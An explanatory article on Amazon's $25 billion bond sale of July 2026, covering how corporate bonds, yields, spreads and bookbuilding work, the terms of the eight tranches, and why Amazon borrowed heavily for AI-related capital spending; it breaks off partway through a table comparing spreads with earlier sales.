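# Amazon's $25 billion bond sale of July 2026 and its widening spreads

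## What are a corporate bond, a yield and a spread?

On 7 July 2026 Amazon, the American online retailer and cloud-computing company, sold $25 billion of bonds. Bank of America called the sale a "surprise", and Amazon had to offer investors extra yield to sell the bonds with the longest maturities. Gerut (2026) wrote in *Amazon's $25 billion 'surprise' bond sale dangled extra yield*, an article for the business magazine Fortune, that the weaker demand might be a warning sign for the AI boom.

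Amazon is one of several "hyperscalers" that sold bonds in 2026. These companies build and run very large data centers, for their own online services and to rent out computing capacity. Gerut counts Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, but there is no official list, so published totals of their borrowing differ. Murugaboopathy (2026), writing for Reuters, left out Microsoft and found that the other four had issued about $194 billion of bonds in 2026 through 7 July. Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026) put the total for all five at nearly $302 billion through 22 July. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) cited an S&P Global count of $225 billion that included related companies such as the chipmaker Nvidia. S&P's total is well below Axios' even though it covers more companies, so the tallies probably also differ in which debts they include.

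### Coupon, price and yield

A corporate bond is a loan to a company, divided into pieces that investors can trade. The company promises to pay interest, called the coupon, usually twice a year, and to repay the bond's face value on a fixed date, called its maturity. *What Are Corporate Bonds?*, a bulletin from the SEC, the US securities regulator, explains that bondholders, unlike shareholders, receive only interest and principal, however profitable the company becomes. In a bankruptcy, they have a claim on the company's assets ahead of shareholders. Someone who lends to Amazon therefore gains little if its data centers are very successful, and cares mainly about whether the company can pay.

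On most bonds the coupon never changes. The price does, because investors go on buying and selling the bond after the company has issued it. The yield to maturity (here simply "yield") is the annual return to someone who buys at today's price and holds the bond to the end. The SEC works this through for a ten-year bond with a face value of $1,000 and a 4% coupon:

| Price paid | Coupon per year | Repaid at maturity | Yield |
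|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $40 | $1,000 | 4.00% |
| $900 | $40 | $1,000 | 5.31% |
| $1,100 | $40 | $1,000 | 2.84% |

A buyer who pays $900 still collects $40 a year and also gains $100 at maturity. The lower price and the gain both raise the yield above the coupon rate.

A bond's price and yield always move in opposite directions, so "the yield rose" and "the price fell" describe the same event. Suppose a bond pays 3% and market rates then rise, so that new bonds of the same quality pay 4%. Nobody will pay full price for the old bond, so an owner who wants to sell has to cut the price until the discount makes up for the lower interest. The old bond then also yields about 4%. An owner who never sells still collects every promised payment, unless the company defaults.

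### The Treasury benchmark and the spread

The US government is so unlikely to default that investors use the yields on its bonds, known as Treasuries, as the base for pricing other bonds. Investors compare each corporate bond with a benchmark, a Treasury of similar maturity. The spread is the corporate bond's yield minus the benchmark's. Traders quote it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

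Amazon's term sheet, the document that fixes the final terms of the July sale, supplies an example. The ten-year notes carry a coupon of 5.300%, and Amazon sold them at 99.686% of face value. An investor paid $996.86 for each $1,000 note, will collect $53 a year, and will get back $1,000 after ten years. The discount of $3.14 lifts the yield slightly above the coupon, to 5.341%. The benchmark Treasury yielded 4.541% at the time, which gives:

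5.341% − 4.541% = 0.800%, or 80 basis points.

That figure is the issue spread, the spread at which investors first bought the bond. An investor with $1 million of the notes earns roughly $8,000 a year more than the Treasury would have paid.

The Treasury's yield makes up about 85% of what Amazon pays on these notes. Amazon's borrowing can therefore become more expensive because Treasury yields have risen, even if investors' view of Amazon hasn't changed. The spread excludes the Treasury yield, so it is a better measure of how lenders view one borrower compared with another. Traders say that a spread widens when it rises and tightens when it falls.

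### Why investors ask for a spread

Investors demand a spread partly because the company might default. They can estimate their expected annual loss by multiplying the chance of default in a year by the share of their money they would lose. Hypothetically, if one borrower in a thousand defaults each year and lenders then lose 60%, the expected loss is 0.06% a year, or 6 basis points.

Actual spreads are far larger than default losses would justify. *The credit spread puzzle* (Amato and Remolona, 2003), an article for the Bank for International Settlements, examined bonds near the bottom of the investment-grade range with three to five years to run. Spreads on these bonds averaged about 170 basis points between 1997 and 2003. Default losses on the same bonds averaged only 20 basis points a year, according to NBIM, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund.

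Part of the gap compensates lenders for the risk that losses will exceed the average. A corporate bond nearly always earns the lender a modest coupon, but in rare cases the lender loses a large part of the principal. Amato and Remolona argue that investors cannot in practice assemble a portfolio large enough to smooth out these losses, which leaves them exposed to above-average losses even when they lend to many borrowers.

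Spreads are also wider when bonds are hard to resell. Corporate bonds mostly trade through dealers, and an owner who needs to sell quickly may have to accept a poor price. Lewis and Petrasek (2019) separated this effect from default risk by comparing corporate bonds fully guaranteed by the US government with similar bonds that were not. The guarantee removes default risk, so any spread the guaranteed bonds still have over Treasuries must come from something else. They estimated this remainder at 16% of the investment-grade spread, and found that it varied with dealers' services, time to maturity and issue size. The same share of Amazon's 80 basis points would be about 13 basis points, though an average from other companies' bonds is only a rough guide.

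Supply also affects spreads. If the same investors have to absorb many similar bonds at once, they will want a higher yield to take more. Siani (2022), in *Raising Bond Capital in Segmented Markets*, tested this by comparing days when many other firms were selling bonds with days when few were. Companies may choose the week of a sale with care, but the day within that week is close to random. Spreads on new bonds rose when other firms issued more on the same day, even though nothing about the borrower had changed.

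A spread combines all of these components into one number, so it does not show which of them has moved. Amazon's spread could widen by 10 basis points even if no investor thought the company more likely to default.

### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies grade borrowers by the risk of default. S&P's scale runs from AAA down through AA, A and BBB, with plus and minus signs for finer steps. Moody's equivalents are Aaa, Aa, A and Baa, with the numbers 1 to 3 for finer steps. Ratings of BBB− or Baa3 and above are investment grade. Lower-rated debt is called high-yield or "junk" debt, and it generally offers more yield in return for a higher risk of default, as the SEC's *What Are High-yield Corporate Bonds?* explains. S&P rates Amazon AA, its third-highest grade, and Moody's rates it A1, its fifth-highest (Gerut's article swaps the two agencies). Both ratings are well within investment grade.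 Agencies review ratings only from time to time, so a bond's spread can change within hours while its rating stays the same.

### Why a long bond loses more

How much does a given rise in yield cost someone who already owns the bond? The answer depends on the bond's duration, a measure of how sensitive its price is to its yield. The rule of thumb in FINRA's *Brush Up on Bonds*, a guide from the body that oversees US brokers, amounts to this:

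price change (in %) ≈ −duration × change in yield (in percentage points)

If a bond's duration is 10, a rise of one percentage point in its yield lowers its price by about 10%. A longer maturity means a higher duration, though the two are not the same.

Take two bonds that both pay a 5% coupon and trade at face value, one with three years to run and the other with 30. Their durations work out at about 2.75 and 15.5. Now let the spread widen by 10 basis points while Treasury yields stay put, so that each bond's yield rises by 0.10 percentage points. The rule gives:

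- three-year bond: −2.75 × 0.10 ≈ −0.28%, or about $2,800 on a $1 million holding
- 30-year bond: −15.5 × 0.10 ≈ −1.55%, or about $15,500 on the same holding

After the widening, a new buyer could get 5.10% elsewhere, and each $1 million of old bonds pays $1,000 a year less than that. The shortfall lasts three years on the short bond and thirty on the long one, and each bond's price has to fall by the present value of its shortfalls. The long bond has ten times as many, but its loss is only between five and six times as large, because money due decades from now is worth less today.

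Amazon's ten-year notes have a duration of roughly 7.7. If their spread widened from 80 to 90 basis points, a $1 million holding would lose about $7,700 in value, nearly a year of the extra income the notes pay over Treasuries.

### How a company sells bonds in a day

A large American company can borrow billions of dollars in a single day. It hires a group of banks, called underwriters, to run the sale. Barclays, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley managed Amazon's. In the morning, the banks announce the deal and its tranches, the separate parts of the deal, each with its own maturity and interest rate. They also announce the price talk, which is the spread they first suggest for each tranche.

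The banks deliberately set price talk high because a generous opening offer attracts investors. They want more orders than they have bonds, since a sale that falls short would embarrass everyone involved. Fund managers, insurers and other large investors then send in orders, often within a few hours, and the total is called the order book. The orders are not legally binding, but Siani points out that the same investors and banks meet in sale after sale, which gives investors a reason to be honest about how much they want.

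Once the book is large enough, the banks tighten the spread, sometimes over several rounds. Some investors reduce their orders or drop out at the lower yield, so the book shrinks from its peak. *Demand Elasticity in the Primary Market for Corporate Bonds* (Hotchkiss, Wang and Zhao, 2026) covers 2,955 investment-grade corporate bonds sold between October 2019 and December 2023. On average, the banks opened at a spread of 159 basis points and finished at 134. The book peaked at 4.4 times the size of the offering, then shrank by 18.6%.

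Amazon's sale followed the same course. The banks cut the spread on its longest notes, which mature in 2066, by about 20 basis points to roughly 125, according to TTNews' *Latest Amazon bond demand cools after March debt sale* (2026), a Bloomberg story. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon launches $25B bond sale to fund AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that orders for the whole deal peaked near $62 billion, then fell to about $41 billion after the banks cut the spreads.

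The cover ratio is the size of the order book divided by the amount of bonds sold. A ratio of three means three dollars of orders for every dollar of bonds. For Amazon's $25 billion sale, the ratio was about 2.5 using the peak order book and about 1.6 using the final one. The press reported both figures, often without saying which book they came from. Comparing one sale's peak ratio with another's final ratio is misleading.

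The last tightening sets the issue spread, the coupon and the price. Whether the company has paid too much depends on where its older bonds are trading. The new-issue concession is the extra yield on a new bond compared with similar existing bonds from the same borrower. If a company's ten-year bonds trade at a spread of 70 basis points and it sells new ones at 80, the concession is 10 basis points. Few companies have an old bond of exactly the right maturity, so analysts usually have to estimate the yield for comparison, and their estimates for the same sale can differ.

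Larger bond issues tend to be harder to sell. Hotchkiss and colleagues found that investors in larger offerings respond less to each additional basis point. They attribute this to the number of investors a big issue needs and the time capital takes to move. The average bond in their sample raised $859 million, while Amazon's eight tranches averaged more than $3 billion each.

After fixing the terms, the banks decide how many bonds each investor gets, a step called allocation. When orders exceed supply, many investors receive less than they asked for. Trading then begins in the secondary market, where investors trade bonds that a company has already issued. Most buyers keep their bonds, but Siani found that around a fifth of a typical issue changes hands within the first week, as short-term investors sell for a quick profit. That profit comes from the gap between the issue spread and the spread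 at the end of the first day's trading. The gap averaged 8 basis points in her data and reached 30 in the COVID-19 crisis of 2020. But an investor who bought Amazon's ten-year notes at 80 basis points and had to sell them at 85 would lose about 0.4% of the price, if Treasury yields had not moved.

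## What did Amazon sell on 7 July 2026, and on what terms?

Amazon borrowed the $25 billion through eight sets of notes due between 2029 and 2066, seven with fixed coupons and one with a floating rate. The sizes and coupons below come from *Amazon.com $25 billion notes offering*, a notice from Davis Polk, the law firm that advised the underwriters' representatives. The spreads come from Investing.com's *Amazon secures $25 billion for AI buildout as bond demand cools* (2026).

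| Due | Years to maturity | Size | Coupon | Spread (basis points) | Interest per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 3 | $0.75 billion | floating | 58 over SOFR | varies |
| 2029 | 3 | $3.5 billion | 4.600% | 40 | $161.0 million |
| 2031 | 5 | $4.25 billion | 4.800% | 55 | $204.0 million |
| 2033 | 7 | $3 billion | 5.100% | 70 | $153.0 million |
| 2036 | 10 | $4.5 billion | 5.300% | 80 | $238.5 million |
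| 2046 | 20 | $2.75 billion | 6.000% | 100 | $165.0 million |
| 2056 | 30 | $4 billion | 6.100% | 110 | $244.0 million |
| 2066 | 40 | $2.25 billion | 6.250% | 125 | $140.6 million |

Banks normally set the coupon on a new note close to its yield so that the note sells for about face value, which makes the coupons a good guide to the yields. The coupon and yield on the ten-year notes differ by only 0.041 percentage points.

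Amazon pays a higher interest rate on longer notes. The 40-year coupon is 1.65 percentage points above the three-year coupon. The wider spread accounts for 0.85 points of that, and higher yields on long Treasuries account for nearly all of the rest. The US government sells no bond longer than 30 years, so banks usually price 40-year corporate notes against the 30-year Treasury. Amazon's coupons are consistent with that practice, since the 40-year coupon is 0.15 points above the 30-year one, which is exactly the difference between their spreads.

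The floating-rate notes pay SOFR, a measure of the cost of borrowing cash overnight against Treasuries, plus 58 basis points (0.58 percentage points). If SOFR stood at 4%, Amazon would pay 4.58%, or about $34 million a year on the $750 million. This spread can't be compared directly with the 40 basis points on the fixed three-year notes, because the two are added to different base rates. Amazon will pay a lower rate on the floating notes than on the fixed ones only if SOFR averages below about 4.02% over the three years.

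### What the borrowing costs

Amazon sold $24.25 billion of fixed-rate notes, on which it pays about $1.31 billion a year in interest, an average rate of 5.39%. Their average spread over Treasuries, weighted by size, is 80 basis points, the same as on the ten-year notes, so Amazon pays about $194 million a year more than the US government would on the same debt.

Each basis point of spread on $25 billion costs Amazon $2.5 million a year, which is very little for a company of its size. If every spread had been 20 basis points wider, Amazon would have paid an extra $50 million a year, a small addition to annual interest of more than $1.3 billion.

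If Amazon repays nothing early, it will pay about $21.2 billion in interest on the fixed-rate notes. The 20-, 30- and 40-year notes raised 36% of the $25 billion but will account for about 77% of that interest, because Amazon will be paying it for decades. Interest on the 40-year notes will total two and a half times their principal.

### How the day went

News of the sale came out early on Tuesday 7 July. *Amazon seeks to raise at least US$25 bil from bond sale*, a Bloomberg report (Smith and Gambale, 2026), described an offering of at least $25 billion in up to eight tranches. Its unnamed sources said the size could grow if investors wanted more. Barclays, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley ran the sale.

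The banks opened with price talk of a spread of about 145 basis points on the 40-year notes. Hoffman (2026), in Semafor's *Amazon returns to the bond market*, noted that this was higher than the price talk on Amazon's longest bonds in March. After taking orders, the banks cut the spread to its final 125 basis points.

The cut of 20 basis points from the opening spread saves Amazon $4.5 million a year on the 40-year notes, or $180 million by 2066. Nobody expected Amazon to pay the opening spread, though, and the cut was slightly smaller than the average of 25 basis points in the sales that Hotchkiss and colleagues studied. Investing.com reported that all eight tranches priced tighter than the initial guidance and attributed this to Amazon's strong credit ratings. The ratings help explain why the spreads started low, but not why they tightened, which is routine.

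The process was quick. Investing.com published its article at 7:55 a.m., and the version updated at 2:40 p.m. listed the final spreads. Amazon filed the final term sheet with the SEC the same day, according to the Reuters report *Amazon aims to raise USD 25 billion from bond sale* (Sophia and Anand, 2026). The sale settled on Thursday 9 July, when investors paid for the notes and received them.

Amazon sold $25 billion of bonds, the minimum reported that morning, although the banks had left room for more. Final orders of almost $41 billion would have covered a larger sale. Amazon may have wanted only $25 billion, or it may have judged that investors would demand wider spreads to buy more.

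### Why was the sale a surprise?

Gerut quotes Bank of America's word "surprise" but does not say why the bank used it. The currency, amount and date are more likely explanations than the borrowing itself, since Amazon had already sold bonds in March, May and June.

Amazon had moved away from dollars in the preceding months. After selling dollar and euro bonds in March, it sold Swiss franc bonds in May. Amazon (2026) reported in an SEC filing that it closed a sale of about C$14 billion of bonds on 12 June, 25 days before the July sale. The Star's *Amazon to raise US$10bil in record bond sale* (2026) quoted a comment that the Canadian deal pointed to "more borrowing in alternative currencies or equity". Alphabet had just raised $85 billion by selling shares, which fitted that pattern. Investors who took this view would not have expected another very large dollar deal from Amazon in early July.

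The amount was also surprising given Bank of America's own forecast. In March the bank predicted that large cloud and AI companies would sell $175 billion of investment-grade bonds in 2026, according to RTTNews' *Bank Of America Boosts Hyperscaler Bond Issuance Forecast* (2026). It expected $65 billion of that to come in the rest of the year, including about $30 billion from Meta. That left about $35 billion for all the other companies, and Amazon's July sale alone would have used up $25 billion of it. By the time of the sale, the bank had counted $194 billion of hyperscaler debt for the year, already more than its March forecast for all of 2026. Bank of America may have raised its forecast between March and July, in which case the sale would have been less surprising.

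Bank of America had already raised its forecast in March, after Amazon sold $54 billion of bonds in several currencies. The bank's earlier estimates had not included that deal.

The sale also came at an unusual time, after Amazon's second quarter ended on 30 June but before the call to discuss its results, which Amazon (2026) scheduled for 30 July. Many companies avoid selling bonds in this period because managers already have a good idea of how the quarter went and investors do not. Amazon's other bond sales of 2026 fell outside such periods. In July, investors had to decide on loans of up to 40 years about three weeks before they could see the latest figures for Amazon's spending and cash flow.

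Of these explanations, Bank of America's note best supports the amount. The bank wrote that the deal should add "even more uncertainty" to the outlook for the supply of hyperscaler and AI bonds. An analyst who had expected Amazon to borrow less, or later, would have had to reconsider how many bonds the other companies might still sell.

### What Amazon can do with the money

Amazon can spend the money on almost anything, because the stated use is "general corporate purposes". Smith and Gambale's source said these may include repaying debt, acquisitions and capital expenditures. An Amazon spokesperson told Reuters that they included future capital expenditures and repaying debt that was about to fall due.

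Many headlines said that Amazon was borrowing to build AI infrastructure, which is a reasonable inference from its spending plans, but no filing ties the money to particular data centers. The exact use of the money also matters less than it might seem. If Amazon used the whole $25 billion to repay old bonds, it would free $25 billion of its own cash for data centers.

SiliconANGLE reported that the notes are senior and unsecured. "Senior" means their holders would be paid before holders of subordinated debt in a bankruptcy. "Unsecured" means Amazon has pledged no particular property against the notes, so noteholders have no special claim on a data center that Amazon builds with the money. An unprofitable data center also doesn't directly harm noteholders as long as Amazon's other businesses bring in enough cash to pay the interest.

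Buyers of Amazon's notes were lending to the whole company, including its online shops and its existing cloud business. Some other data-center debt is tied to a single project. The DESK's *Amazon issues bumper debt offering* mentions that Meta issued debt through a special purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity, to finance a project in Texas. Investors in that kind of debt need to study the project itself.

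### The credit ratings

Fitch, the third large rating agency, rated the notes AA−, one step below S&P's AA and one step above Moody's A1. Even Moody's would have to lower its rating by six steps before the notes became junk.

Gerut's article in Fortune swapped Moody's and S&P, and also printed A1 as "S1", which is not a long-term grade at either agency. These errors do not affect its argument, because it correctly described the debt as investment grade.

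### Did Amazon say it had finished borrowing?

People with knowledge of the deal told Bloomberg that the sale met Amazon's US dollar funding needs for 2026. Any further dollar sale that year would be "opportunistic", according to the Bloomberg story that TTNews carried. This means Amazon did not need to sell more dollar bonds but might if conditions were attractive.

Two other outlets reported the statement more broadly, leaving out its limit to dollar debt and its exception for opportunistic sales. SiliconANGLE wrote that Amazon had told the underwriters it did not plan to borrow again that year. Tolomia (2026), in *Amazon is raising at least $25 billion in a new bond sale*, written for the business site Quartz, reported that Amazon "won't issue more debt this year". Bloomberg's wording is safer to rely on because its reporters spoke to the people involved, and both other articles drew on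 its coverage.

Even in its narrow form, the statement did not commit Amazon to anything. It came from unnamed people, and Amazon did not immediately respond when Bloomberg asked for comment. It was also convenient for anyone trying to sell the notes. GlobalCapital's *The hyperscaler hype could be fading* quoted an investor who said that buyers were increasingly willing to hold out for cheaper bonds because the big technology companies were likely to borrow again soon. A buyer who believed that Amazon had finished its dollar borrowing for the year had less reason to wait.

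Reuters' *Amazon set to raise over $5 billion in first sterling bond sale* (2026) reported that Amazon began its first sale of sterling bonds in September. The sale was consistent with Bloomberg's wording but contradicted the claim that Amazon would issue no more debt in 2026.

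## Why did Amazon need to borrow?

Amazon's operations generated $148.5 billion in cash in the twelve months to 31 March 2026, 30% more than in the previous twelve months. The company spent nearly all of it on buildings and equipment. In its first-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported that free cash flow had fallen from $25.9 billion to $1.2 billion and attributed most of the fall to investment in AI. These were its latest accounts at the time of the July sale.

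Free cash flow is what remains of the cash from operations after capital expenditure, the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as data centers. Amazon calculates it like this:

| Twelve months to 31 March | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | $113.9 billion | $148.5 billion | +$34.6 billion |
| Minus purchases of property and equipment | $93.1 billion | $151.0 billion | +$57.9 billion |
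| Plus proceeds from equipment sales and incentives | $5.1 billion | $3.7 billion | −$1.4 billion |
| Free cash flow | $25.9 billion | $1.2 billion | −$24.7 billion |

Even these figures leave out construction work that Amazon has not yet paid for. According to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report it files with the SEC, Amazon's unpaid bills for property and equipment grew by $17.0 billion over the same twelve months. If Amazon had paid that $17.0 billion within the period, its free cash flow would have been about −$16 billion.

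Net income for the first quarter, by contrast, rose from $17.1 billion to $30.3 billion, but that included a non-cash pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on Amazon's investments in the AI company Anthropic. Accounting rules also spread the cost of a data center over the years a company uses it, so a building that Amazon pays for in 2026 reduces that year's profit only slightly.

### The plan for 2026

In February, Amazon (2026) forecast capital expenditure of about $200 billion for the year, an increase of more than half. It had spent $131.8 billion in 2025, or $128.3 billion after subtracting proceeds from equipment sales and incentives. The $200 billion covers the whole company, including warehouses and a satellite network. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud-computing business, accounted for about 75% of the property and equipment that Amazon added in the first quarter.

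Amazon's capital expenditure in the first quarter was $43.2 billion. (Some press reports gave $44.2 billion, the figure before subtracting proceeds from equipment sales and incentives.) Operations brought in $26.0 billion in cash, which left a gap of $17.2 billion. Cash flow is usually weak in the first quarter because Amazon pays suppliers for goods it sold over the holidays, but the gap a year earlier was only $7.2 billion.

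Amazon's operating cash flow would have had to grow 43% in 2026 to cover the $200 billion of capital expenditure it had planned for the year. It grew 20% in 2025. At that rate, it would reach about $167 billion in 2026, leaving Amazon $33 billion short. At the 30% rate of the latest twelve months, the shortfall would be about $19 billion. Three weeks after the bond sale, Amazon raised its planned capital expenditure to $220 billion and reported free cash flow of −$7.6 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

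### Why faster growth lowers cash flow first

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, explained the fall in free cash flow in his annual letter to shareholders, which Amazon (2026) excerpted on its website in April. AWS has to pay for land, power, buildings, chips and servers, typically 6 to 24 months before it starts billing customers for their use. The assets then earn money over their useful lives, which Jassy put at more than 30 years for data centers and five to six years for chips, servers and networking equipment.

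A simplified example shows why growth makes the problem worse. Suppose a company pays $100 million for equipment, waits a year, and then earns $30 million a year from it for six years, after running costs. The equipment returns $180 million in total, a good investment. Now suppose the company raises its spending by half in each of the next two years and then holds it steady:

| Year | Spent | Received | Net cash flow |
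|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $0 | −$100 million |
| 2 | $150 million | $30 million | −$120 million |
| 3 | $225 million | $75 million | −$150 million |
| 4 | $225 million | $142.5 million | −$82.5 million |
| 5 | $225 million | $210 million | −$15 million |
| 6 | $225 million | $277.5 million | +$52.5 million |

The company has to find $467.5 million before its cash flow turns positive. If it had kept spending at $100 million a year, it would have needed only $220 million, and its cash flow would have turned positive a year sooner.

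Jassy's account of the mechanism is sound, but a bad investment would produce the same pattern at first. If the equipment in the example earned only $15 million a year, it would never recover its cost. The first year would look identical, and the shortfall in the third year would be $187.5 million instead of $150 million. An outsider who doesn't know what the equipment should earn could easily mistake one case for the other. Jassy wrote that AWS had been through this cycle in its first big wave of growth and "liked the results". He also wrote that much of the AWS capacity Amazon was paying for in 2026 would start to earn money in 2027 and 2028, so the accounts of July 2026 could not show whether the investment was a good one.

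### What Amazon borrowed

Until late 2025 Amazon was paying down its debt. In the twelve months to March 2025 it repaid $8.9 billion of long-term debt and took on only $0.7 billion. The bonds it sold that November were its first in dollars since 2022, as TechInformed noted. Its borrowing from then until July 2026 was as follows:

| Date | Type of borrowing | Value in US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Dollar bonds | $15.0 billion |
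| 10 March 2026 | Dollar bonds | $37.0 billion |
| 11 March 2026 | Euro bonds (€14.5 billion) | $16.8 billion |
| 12 May 2026 | Swiss franc bonds (CHF 2.82 billion) | $3.6 billion |
| 8 June 2026 | Canadian dollar bonds (C$14 billion) | $10.0 billion |
| 8 June 2026 | Delayed-draw term loan | up to $17.5 billion |
| 7 July 2026 | Dollar bonds | $25.0 billion |

In a delayed-draw term loan, banks commit to lend money when the borrower asks for it, within an agreed period. Signing one brings in no cash by itself.

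Press reports gave two different totals because they covered different periods. Bank of America put Amazon's debt issuance for 2026 at $92 billion, and the five bond sales from March to July in the table add up to $92.4 billion. A Bloomberg story carried by TTNews counted more than $100 billion "over the past year". Adding the November sale brings the table's total to $107.4 billion. Neither press total includes the term loan, which would bring the borrowing Amazon arranged over the whole period to almost $125 billion.

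Amazon had $121.8 billion of notes outstanding at the end of March. The sales in May, June and July would take that to about $160 billion, before any repayments. The company's borrowings were $58 billion at the end of October 2025, according to *Amazon makes market history with largest corporate bond sale ever* (2026), a report in the capital markets trade publication IFR.

### Why borrow with $143 billion in hand?

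Amazon held $143.1 billion of cash and marketable securities at the end of March, so it was not about to run out of money. It could also have borrowed up to $30 billion through commercial paper (short-term company debt) and $20 billion through bank credit lines, and it had used neither.

The cash pile was that large only because Amazon had just borrowed. In the first quarter, capital expenditure and investments in other companies exceeded cash from operations by $32.6 billion. Amazon raised $53.4 billion in new long-term debt, which covered the gap and added about $20 billion to its reserves. Without that debt, it would have ended the quarter with roughly $90 billion, down from $123.0 billion at the start of the year. Amazon also owed its suppliers and other trade creditors $124.7 billion, so not all of the reserve was spare.

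A company with monthly construction bills also has reason to borrow early, because the bond market may be closed when it needs the money. IFR reported that the war in the Middle East had shut the US market for new bonds the day before Amazon's March sale.

Repaying debt was one stated use of both the July and May money, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Prepares to Sell First Swiss Franc Bond in AI Push* (2026). But it can account for only a small part of the total. At the end of March, Amazon owed $5.9 billion in principal and interest on its long-term debt for the rest of 2026, and $13.6 billion for 2027.

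### Was the March money for a stake in OpenAI?

Amazon invested $15.0 billion in OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, during the first quarter, and agreed to invest another $35.0 billion if OpenAI reaches certain milestones or lists its shares on a US stock exchange. IFR wrote that Amazon sold its March bonds as it gathered money to buy a large stake in OpenAI, but Amazon said in its quarterly report that the bonds were for "general corporate purposes" and that it expected to pay for the OpenAI investment "with cash on hand".

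The two accounts can be reconciled. Amazon started the year with enough cash to pay the $15.0 billion for its OpenAI investment without selling bonds, so the filing is credible. But money raised from bonds also becomes cash on hand, and the investment made up almost half of the quarter's $32.6 billion gap. Amazon's filings do not tie the bonds to OpenAI, though the investment increased the amount of cash Amazon had to replace.

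Investments of this kind help explain why Amazon borrowed so much more than its data centers seemed to require. Its estimated shortfall on capital expenditure for 2026 was between $19 billion and $33 billion, but it had sold $92 billion of bonds by July. The $50 billion for OpenAI and the $5 billion Amazon put into Anthropic after March would raise its needs to between $74 billion and $88 billion. Amazon also agreed to make up to $20 billion more available to Anthropic, in stages, as it delivers computing capacity. Amazon can't choose when some of these payments fall due, which is another reason to keep a large reserve.

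### Why borrow in several currencies?

Selling bonds abroad gives Amazon more lenders and leaves dollar investors with fewer Amazon bonds to absorb. Many European insurers and pension funds prefer bonds in their own currencies because they owe their customers euros or francs. Zachary Griffiths of the research firm CreditSights said in Transport Topics' *Amazon Raises $37B From US Bond Sale That Could Hit $50B* (2026) that the large cloud companies "need to tap every investor base".

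Smaller markets can absorb less debt, however, and Amazon could hardly have raised another $25 billion in Canada in July. Its Canadian sale was already the largest by any company in that market, well above Alphabet's record of C$8.5 billion, set a month before, according to Reuters' *Amazon issues record-setting Canadian dollar-denominated corporate bond deal* (2026). Orders came to a little over C$28 billion, about twice the amount on sale, and Transport Topics' *Amazon Sells C$14 Billion in Bonds, Sets Canadian Record* reported that the deal helped push spreads wider by as much as 3 basis points.

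Foreign bonds also tend to carry lower interest rates, but a lower rate doesn't always mean a smaller spread over government bonds. Amazon's Canadian notes due in 2056 pay a coupon of 5.000%, according to its *Form 8-K* (2026), while the US dollar notes it sold in July that mature the same year pay 6.100%. Yet both were issued at a spread of 110 basis points, and the Canadian and US dollar notes due in 2029 were both issued at 40. Canadian investors asked for the same extra yield as American ones, and the coupon was lower because the Canadian government pays less to borrow than the US government does.

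To spend the money in the United States, Amazon can exchange its Canadian dollars for US dollars and use a currency swap, a contract that fixes the rate at which it will exchange them back. The price of the swap reflects the difference between interest rates in the two countries, so it cancels most of the apparent saving. Morningstar's *How Amazon and Alphabet Are Borrowing Billions in Europe for AI* (2026) nonetheless reported that American technology companies could borrow more cheaply in euros, even after swapping the money into dollars. It also quoted Sven Wagner, a Swiss portfolio manager, as saying that Amazon's franc bonds had spreads "clearly above" those on its dollar bonds. The wider spread makes it doubtful that Amazon sold the franc bonds to borrow more cheaply, although the final cost depends on the terms of any swap.

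Amazon gives a different reason for the euro bonds in its filing, which is to hedge the value of its European businesses. When the euro weakens, those businesses are worth less in dollars, but Amazon's euro debt also shrinks in dollars, which offsets part of the loss. Amazon designated the whole €14.5 billion as a hedge of this kind. That suggests it didn't swap the debt into dollars, since doing so would have undone the protection.

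### Amazon's case for spending, and the doubts

Amazon defends its spending by saying that customers want more computing than it can supply. AWS revenue grew by 28% in the first quarter, its fastest growth in 15 quarters. Jassy wrote that two large customers had asked to buy all of the 2026 capacity of Graviton, Amazon's in-house general-purpose processor, and that Amazon had to refuse. According to the transcript of *AMZN Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Amazon had largely sold out of its Trainium2 AI chips, and customers had already reserved much of the supply of Trainium4, which was about 18 months from broad release.

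Jassy also wrote that Amazon was not spending $200 billion "on a hunch", because customers had already committed to a "substantial portion" of the AWS capacity the money would pay for. He gave no percentage. At the end of March, customers had contracts for about $364 billion of future services, mostly from AWS. That is more than two years of AWS revenue at the current rate. The total excludes a new agreement with Anthropic worth over $100 billion.

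These contracts are good evidence of demand, but a large share comes from two young companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had committed to spend $138 billion over several years. If nearly all of that remained unspent, the two companies would account for about half of the total once the new Anthropic agreement is added. Jassy told analysts that the backlog had "reasonable breadth" and did not depend on one or two customers. But OpenAI and Anthropic rely on outside investors, including Amazon, for part of their funding, so some of the cash Amazon raises may come back to it as AWS revenue. The contracts would be worth much less if either company failed to grow as planned.

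Lenders had already shown some concern about this. According to Bloomberg's *Amazon Sells Swiss Franc Bond Offering in Record Six Parts* (2026), the bonds of American companies linked to data centers fell in late April after a report that OpenAI had missed its targets for users and sales.

Shareholders doubted the $200 billion plan from the start. It was larger than analysts had expected, and The Daily Upside (2026) wrote that investors "hated the idea" and that the share price had not fully recovered by April. One reason for the doubts was that AI was still a small business for Amazon, with revenue running at just over $15 billion a year, about a tenth of AWS's total. The new capacity also serves other customers, but to justify spending on this scale, AI revenue would have to grow many times over within the five or six years that the chips last. Jassy's letter reassured some people. Amazon's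 shares rose by more than 5% on the day it came out, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy highlights AI growth in annual shareholder letter* (2026).

Lenders faced less risk than shareholders. Amazon's operating income of $23.9 billion in the first quarter was about 30 times its interest expense of $800 million, and the July notes add only about $330 million a quarter to that expense.

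## How much more did Amazon pay than in its earlier bond sales?

Amazon's spreads in July were slightly wider than in March and much wider than in November 2025. All three sales were in dollars and included notes of about 3, 5, 10, 30 and 40 years, so their spreads can be compared directly. The spreads for the 17 November sale come from Amazon's *Final Term Sheet* (2025), and the others come from its term sheets of 10 March and 7 July 2026.

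| Maturity | November 2025 (basis points) | March 2026 | July 2026 | Change, November to March | Change, March to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 30 | 40 | 40 | +10 | 0 |
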